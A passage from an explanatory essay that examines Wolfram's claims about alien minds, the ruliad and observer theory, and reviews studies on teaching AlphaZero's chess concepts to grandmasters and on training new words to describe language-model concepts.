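Wolfram would reply that he claimed little. He introduces the experiments as "a very rough approximation" and calls the results a small taste of "at least one approximation" to alien imagery. He acknowledges many differences between brains and artificial networks but expects the main phenomena to hold for both. He also says that his changes stay close to human minds. He counts any mind that works differently as somewhat alien, so if a damaged generator has a mind, it qualifies almost by definition.

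These qualifications are fair, but they concern how much the altered network differs from a human mind, and the objection is about whether damage makes it more like an alien one. If it did, more of the right kind of damage should produce pictures that follow some unfamiliar order. In Wolfram's experiments, more damage mostly leads to noise or blankness. He thinks some of the strange pictures may have a rich structure that people can't yet describe. That is possible for the intermediate pictures, but he has no test to distinguish such structure from the remains of human structure.

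### Whose mental imagery?

"Mental imagery" usually means an experience, such as picturing a cat that isn't there. Wolfram uses the phrase for the picture the generator produces, and he puts both "mental imagery" and "mind's eye" in quotation marks. The phrase is harmless as a name for an output, but it is misleading if readers take the output as a view of what the system experiences, because no experiment here tests whether it experiences anything.

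Even if an inner image need not be experienced, the final picture is an odd candidate for one, because the decoder produces it after the U-net has finished and the U-net never receives it. The activity inside the U-net is a better candidate. Tinaz and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a prompt about men walking on a dirt path with palm trees behind them. During the first step, the model's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable, but they could already predict roughly where the men and the trees would appear from its internal activity. The network therefore represents a scene before there is a recognisable picture. This doesn't show that the network has experiences, since an architect's plan also represents a building before it exists.

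## How does Wolfram's theory of observers account for alien minds, and can their concepts be translated?

Wolfram's theory describes a mind by how it samples the world, so it doesn't depend on whether the mind has experiences that other people can check. He takes the world to be, at bottom, the ruliad, an idea he explains most fully in the Wolfram Institute's *The Concept of the Ruliad*, which he wrote before the image experiments.

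### What is in the ruliad?

Wolfram builds up the ruliad from simple rules for rewriting strings of letters. Suppose that A may become AB, and BB may become A. Starting from A, the string can only become AB and then ABB. ABB can become either ABBB or AA, but each of those can become AAB or ABA at the next step, so histories that split can merge again. Wolfram calls a map of all such histories a multiway graph. The ruliad is the limit of this map with every possible rule, every starting state and infinitely many steps. He admits that he has yet to work out many subtleties in how to take that limit.

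Wolfram expects the same ruliad to result whether one starts from strings, grids of cells or Turing machines (simple idealised computers). He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the hypothesis that nearly all systems above some low threshold are capable of equally sophisticated computation. If the principle holds, most rules should be universal, meaning that each can be programmed to imitate any other. Mathematicians have proved that many particular systems are universal, but the claim about nearly all systems is still unproved.

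Many of these systems are also computationally irreducible, so the only general way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. Wolfram argues that any such system must still contain infinitely many pockets of reducibility, regularities that let an observer predict some of its behavior without running every step. For example, the pressure of a gas obeys a simple law, even though nobody can follow every molecule.

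### Minds as positions, concepts as particles

Rulial space is a slice through the ruliad in which different places correspond to different rules. A mind's position in this space depends on its senses, its brain, its history and the language it uses to describe things. In the essay on alien minds, Wolfram places human minds mostly close together, animal minds further away and more alien minds further still.

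Wolfram therefore treats communication between minds as a kind of motion. In his physics, an electron moving through space is made of different "atoms of space" at each place but remains an electron. He suggests that concepts also keep their identity as they move through rulial space. Two people's brains represent a fish differently, but when one says "fish", the other thinks of a fish. This is why he treats the edge of cat island as a measure of how far the concept of a cat extends.

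The analogy is loose. Physicists can specify what stays the same when an electron moves, such as its mass and charge. Wolfram supposes that a rulial particle would be some topologically stable structure, but he doesn't identify that structure for the concept of a fish or a cat. Without it, the only evidence that a concept has stayed intact as it moves through rulial space is that a person still recognises it.

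Wolfram also doesn't say how he measures distance when he describes his altered networks as close to us in rulial space. The Wolfram Institute essay defines the distance between two rules as how long a program takes to translate one into the other, but this definition doesn't work well for the image generator. Every altered version of the U-net performs about the same number of operations, and a computer can switch between versions by loading different weights. Translation time would therefore put a slightly altered network that draws cats and a completely random one that draws noise at about the same distance from the original. Wolfram must have some other measure in mind.

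### Must a translator exist?

Wolfram asks whether people who don't understand an alien picture could "just train a translator". He answers that this must be possible at some level, because the Principle of Computational Equivalence makes the ruliad fundamentally uniform. However, the translator would probably have to do an irreducible amount of computation, which would put it beyond a mind like ours. At best, people can hope for a partial translation that uses pockets of reducibility.

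The first step of this argument is the weakest. Universality guarantees that one system can imitate another, but it doesn't guarantee that what a network is doing can be expressed in concepts that people have or could learn, which translation would require. Wolfram's computer ran every one of his altered networks exactly, and that didn't make the pictures any easier to understand. The amount of computation isn't the main obstacle here, since each picture takes a fixed number of steps.

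Partial translation is more plausible, but the argument for it shows only that some regularities exist, not that they are interesting. The graininess of Wolfram's pictures, for example, is a regularity that probably comes from the network's filters rather than from any alien idea.

Wolfram's best example of a regularity that people overlooked is the fractal. Mosaic artisans were making nested patterns in the early 1200s, but he writes that nobody seems to have discussed them systematically until the late twentieth century, when the idea of fractals gave people a way to describe them. He thinks some of the shapes in his pictures may eventually get names too. That is possible, but fractals are an example chosen with hindsight, and most nameless patterns have probably stayed nameless because nobody had a use for them.

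### Observers as systems that ignore differences

Five months after the image experiments, Wolfram's *Observer Theory* (December 2023) gave a more general account of what observers do. Its central idea is equivalencing, or treating many different states as the same. In a simple case, a piston that measures the pressure of a gas responds in the same way to countless arrangements of molecules that push it equally hard.

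Observers often use attractors to treat different inputs as the same. Each rock a person sees produces a different pattern of activity in the brain, but Wolfram supposes that all these patterns evolve towards the same final state, the attractor, which is the concept of a rock. The word "rock" packages that state so that another person can unpack it. For this to work, the word's meaning must change slowly compared with how often people use it.

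Wolfram adds further conditions to distinguish a mind from a piston. An observer must treat enough different inputs as equivalent, but not too many, since a device that gave the same reading for everything would observe nothing useful. A mind must also have rich activity of its own and process more information internally than it takes in.

By this standard, Stable Diffusion does little observing when it generates an image. Different starting noise gives different cats, so the generator preserves many of the differences in that noise. Most of the equivalencing happens when a person looks at dozens of pictures and calls them all cats.

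### Is the theory circular, and can anyone test it?

Wolfram says that observers persist through time because they treat their own successive states as equivalent, even though those states are made of different elements. But an observer must already exist to do this. Wolfram concedes that this is "at least on the face of it circular" and that he needs some further assumption to avoid the circularity.

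Wolfram suggests that size helps define observers like us. We are large enough for small-scale details to average out, but tiny compared with the whole ruliad. He proposes measuring this size in emes, his name for the ruliad's smallest elements, but gives no figure for a person, a bat or a neural network. Size can't be enough, because a rock is also large compared with its smallest parts and tiny compared with the ruliad. He adds that observers like us belong to a community that communicates, which excludes the rock but might also exclude a solitary alien.

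The ruliad is also hard to test because it contains every possible computation, so no computable behaviour could count against it. In the Wolfram Institute essay, Wolfram says the falsifiable part of his theory is his claim that observers are computationally bounded, persist, and never "hypercompute", meaning they never get the result of infinitely many steps in a finite time. He argues that boundedness and persistence alone lead to general relativity, quantum mechanics and the second law of thermodynamics. That would be impressive, but physicists already knew those laws, and Wolfram acknowledges that he can't yet derive details such as the parameters of the Standard Model of particle physics.

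Even a successful derivation of physics would leave the part about alien minds largely untested. Wolfram suggests that the motions of molecules in a box of gas could be a vast alien civilisation to an observer who parsed them differently. In *Observer Theory* he asks whether anyone can tell from outside that a system contains an observer, and answers "Ultimately not". If he is right, no observation could show that he had placed a mind in the wrong part of rulial space or counted something as a mind when it wasn't one.

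### Concepts that have no words

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (May 2025), Wolfram notes that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, while today's neural networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", clusters of similar internal activity that mostly have no name in any human language. He doesn't assume that all of them are worth naming, since some may be by-products of how a network compresses its data. He thinks the main question is whether a concept is useful outside its particular place in the network.

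Someone with a bigger brain could presumably handle more words and say in one word what now takes a phrase, which would make communication faster. But the language would take longer to learn, and slight variations in meaning would be harder to express. Wolfram compares this to technical jargon, which has the same advantages and drawbacks.

He also returns to interconcept space, which he now describes as places "where we could have concepts, but don't, at least yet". But he doubts that a mind could think with a continuous range of concepts, such as "cat and dog and everything in between". Brain activity is always changing, so a thought can last only if the brain packages it in some robust, discrete form. He adds that there is no robust theory of computation for real numbers to show how continuous concepts would fit together. By his later account, the points between a dog and a cat on his 2023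 maps are only raw material for concepts, and somebody would still have to group some of them together and find a use for the group.

Wolfram expects translation to be possible between brains of a similar size that have learned from similar environments, much as it is between human languages. It would be harder between brains that had sampled different "slices of reality". A creature that sensed only flowing fluids, for instance, might have little use for the idea of an object. A person listening to a much bigger brain might understand only fragments, like a dog that picks out an occasional "sit" or "fetch" from a conversation about philosophy.

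### Teaching a machine's chess ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to test partial translation, because people and machines play with the same board, rules and goal. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human knowledge of the game, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

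They represented a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected, and solved

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

Here *z*⁺ is the activity along the preferred sequence, and *z*⁻ is that along a rejected one. The concept must therefore be at least as strong in the preferred sequence as in the rejected one at every step. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in *v*, makes most of those values zero, which keeps the concept simple.

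This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to only a single position. Schut and colleagues eliminated 97.6 per cent of them by keeping only those they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because the network's activity during human games could account for those concepts too well, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

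Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

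Their combined score increased from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from another square, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the black king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out better. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. After studying the concept behind this puzzle, the grandmaster's score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

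This is good evidence that strong players can learn something from a machine's internal activity, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts, because no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have primed the players to look for strange moves, although they think this is less likely with such experienced players. If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them without words. Schut and colleagues struggled to describe what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Wolfram usually imagines communicating a concept with a word, but examples may sometimes work better.

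Another chess program shows that overlap with human concepts can vary within a single network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but those layers may instead be discarding information they no longer need to choose a move. Either way, assigning a mind a single position in rulial space seems too simple, because one part of this network is much closer to human thinking than another.

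### New words for machine concepts

If existing words can't describe a machine's concepts, people could invent new ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They accept that a long enough description in ordinary language may be possible, but say it would be as cumbersome as explaining what a house is every time one wanted to mention it. A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's idea of "good", for example, is the same as theirs.

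Their method resembles textual inversion, but in a language model. They train the numbers for a new word until prompts containing it lead to the desired kind of answer. Of the three words they tried, two conveyed human ideas to the model, one about the length of an answer and one about variety.

The third worked in the opposite direction. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma, a small Google model, score its own answers, then trained a new word on the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". The difference is small, but the word helped reveal that refusals were often among the answers Gemma scored lowest, since asking for the opposite of "good" could produce a refusal.

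In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and deliberately wrong answers. They measured how far each new word moved Gemma from its normal behaviour towards the training examples. On average, the words covered 92 per cent of that distance. They then asked Gemma to explain the words in English and used its explanations in prompts instead of the words. The explanations covered 83 per cent on average, but results varied widely. A word that made Gemma use "like" very often covered 103 per cent, while Gemma's explanation of it covered 32 per cent.

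The 83 per cent measures how well the explanations work on Gemma, not how well people understand them. Gemma suggested "lack" as one synonym for a new word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median response from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model that had never learned the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people wouldn't normally use it to ask for brevity.

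In Wolfram's terms, a concept passed between two machines in a form that people wouldn't readily recognise. The concept, brevity, was familiar, and only the word for it was strange. The researchers chose the other six concepts too, so these experiments show that a model can learn new words for human ideas and partly explain them. They don't test whether it could explain an idea that people don't already have.
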